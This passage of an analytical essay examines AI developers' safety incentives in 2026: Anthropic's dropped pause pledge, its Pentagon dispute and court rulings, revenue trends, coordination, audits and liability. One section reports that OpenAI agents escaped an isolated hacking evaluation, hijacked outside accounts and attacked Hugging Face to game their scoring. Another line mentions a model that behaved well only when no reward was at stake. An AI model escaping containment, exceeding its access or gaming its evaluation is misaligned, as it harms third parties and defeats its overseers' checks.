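But the exception covers a close race, when a developer is most tempted to neglect safety. A company that is far ahead can pause without losing much, so promising to pause only then is a weak commitment. Every developer in a close race could also justify continuing by pointing out, correctly, that the others hadn't stopped.

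Investors don't seem to have minded. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company's valuation rose by more than $900 billion after the first cut. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. A poor grade clearly didn't stop investors, but this doesn't show that they wanted less caution, because they had many other reasons to buy shares in a fast-growing AI company.

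A company can also weaken a safety promise without becoming less careful. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). The weaker promise mainly affects outsiders, who have less to hold the company to the next time a delay would be expensive.

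### Refusing the Pentagon

Cowen expected armed forces to pay for extreme obedience, and in early 2026 the US Department of War demanded more obedience than Anthropic would provide. The company held a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department demanded "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

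On 27 February, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Contractors must now certify that they comply (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). The sanction affects much more than one cancelled contract, because contractors that find it awkward to keep their military and civilian work apart may drop Claude altogether.

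The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation. She found that the law behind it covered sabotage by an adversary, not Anthropic's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had done this, whatever its motive, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also cited occasions when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The dissenting judge, Karen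 LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

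The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That would go far beyond the two uses at issue in the original dispute. The military still used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to the same article.

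Anthropic could afford to refuse, since the whole $200 million contract was worth less than 2% of its second-quarter revenue. The wider sanctions cost more. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has tested that estimate. A smaller developer that relied on military contracts might have had to give in or close. If a rival accepts the terms Anthropic rejected, the army gets the same capabilities from a different supplier.

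Whether the refusal protected the public depends on who should decide how a state uses AI. A supporter of the department could say that voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company, and that Congress should ban any lawful use that people find intolerable. Anthropic's defenders could reply that a seller may choose what it sells, and that laws written before AI may permit surveillance that nobody then had the staff to carry out. Both arguments seem reasonable to me as far as they go, but besides taking its business elsewhere, the department penalised the company through its other customers, which gave every developer a reason to train models that refuse less.

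### Who paid for the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped, took over outside accounts and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, which is an extreme form of cheating on a test.

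Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. So Hugging Face had to find the intrusion, deal with it and warn people before OpenAI knew what had happened. Hugging Face hadn't hired these agents or agreed to any risk.

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August and faced a Senate inquiry. These setbacks may have given it good reason to prevent another attack even if it never paid Hugging Face anything, since a company's own losses deter it whether or not it compensates the victim. But none of the pressure came from customers cancelling purchases, because nobody had bought the agents' work. Customers could respond only by thinking worse of OpenAI's other products.

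Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to protect itself, because as a technology company it could trace an attack and publicise it. Rai mentions that another experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. Patients with records in such a database can't monitor it, so they depend on the health system or OpenAI to tell them if something goes wrong.

### Whether buyers reward caution

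Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, but its quarterly revenue makes it hard to argue that its sales have grown so much because buyers pay for caution. Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second, for a first-half total of $16.3 billion.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Events bearing on caution | Other events |
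|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | not given | Dropped the pledge to pause; refused the Pentagon | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | about 145% | Sanctions in force | |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | Won one ruling and lost another | OpenAI cut prices fivefold; Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20%; GPT-6 Astra launched |

In the same week of February, Anthropic loosened its safety policy, which made it look less cautious, and refused the Pentagon, which made it look more cautious. Its sales then more than doubled, and either event, or neither, may have been the cause. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, although Anthropic hadn't obviously become more or less cautious in the meantime.

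Model quality explains more of Anthropic's sales than its reputation does. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Mowshowitz links the third-quarter slowdown to unpopular models, the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and data retention problems with Claude Fable. The Indian Express reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. They already knew Anthropic's reputation when they signed up, so it is unlikely to be the main reason their spending rose so much.

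Price matters too. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Developers seem to send large amounts of routine work to cheap models and pay more for work they care about. Some of them may be paying for reliability, which overlaps with good behaviour, but the figures don't show whether they chose a model because it stays within its authority or because it writes better code.

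Caution can also put buyers off. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the Pentagon dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage the brand. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such documents, so neither warning shows how many customers would leave.

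A better test would compare the same buyers' spending on two models of similar ability and price, one of which had recently done something alarming. Platforms like Vercel could run this test on their own records.

### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will take the other steps only if the rest of the industry does.

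A made-up example illustrates the claim that one company can't usefully slow down alone. Two developers share customers who spend a total of 100 per quarter. Each sells 50 if both race or both slow down. If only one slows down, it sells 30 and its rival sells 70. Each developer that races also creates an expected loss of 40, of which it bears only 5.

A developer would lose 20 in sales and save only 5 by slowing down alone, so it keeps racing. If both slow down, each still sells 50 and saves 5, and everyone else avoids an expected loss of 70. But either developer could gain 15 by secretly speeding up again. A similar incentive broke the price agreements between vending-machine models. Evaluators inside each company would make cheating easier to spot, which may be why Amodei put them first, but somebody would still have to punish the cheating.

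The example assumes that customers spend as much when models improve more slowly. If they spent less, slowing down would cost both companies money. That would be hard for Anthropic, which has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers whatever happens to its sales. Its shareholders are less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is legally required to balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, and that its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Its managers are therefore unusually free to give up profit, as long as the company can still pay what it owes.

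A long pause by a few American companies could also let developers outside the agreement catch up. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by about four months. However, the developers outside the agreement might also slow down if they had less to imitate.

A sceptic could see the call for coordination as self-interested. Companies that agree to release new models less often would save on training and sell their existing models for longer, and a cartel would want much the same thing. Support for coordination therefore doesn't prove that a company is worried about safety. Letting in evaluators who might find something embarrassing is better evidence, because it exposes the company to a risk that its rivals can avoid.

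### Promises, audits and damages

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing, and it has no legal force. In the example above, the accord would reduce the 15 a developer gains by racing only if breaking a public promise hurt its sales or its standing with the government.

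A law that required audits would change the incentives more. Every developer it covered would pay for an audit, so a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage to rivals that skipped it. No company could dismiss its auditor because the findings were unwelcome, but a company could still choose a lenient one if the law let it pick and pay its own. Audits would also have to look beyond ordinary tests, since the reward-seeking model that Anthropic's researchers trained behaved well whenever there was no score to gain.

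Developers can also face lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that it could be sued over harm its models cause, and that the models might gain access to other people's systems against a user's wishes. The threat of damages could work well for an ordinary data leak, since it would lead the firm in the earlier example to buy the agent that leaks fewer records.

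Damages work less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If its developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, the developer's own expected loss would be only $50 million a year. It would have a financial reason to spend up to $50 million a year on prevention, while the public would want it to spend up to 20 times as much. Insurance might not close the gap. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For harms on this scale, the law would have to require precautions in advance, because there might be nobody able to pay afterwards.
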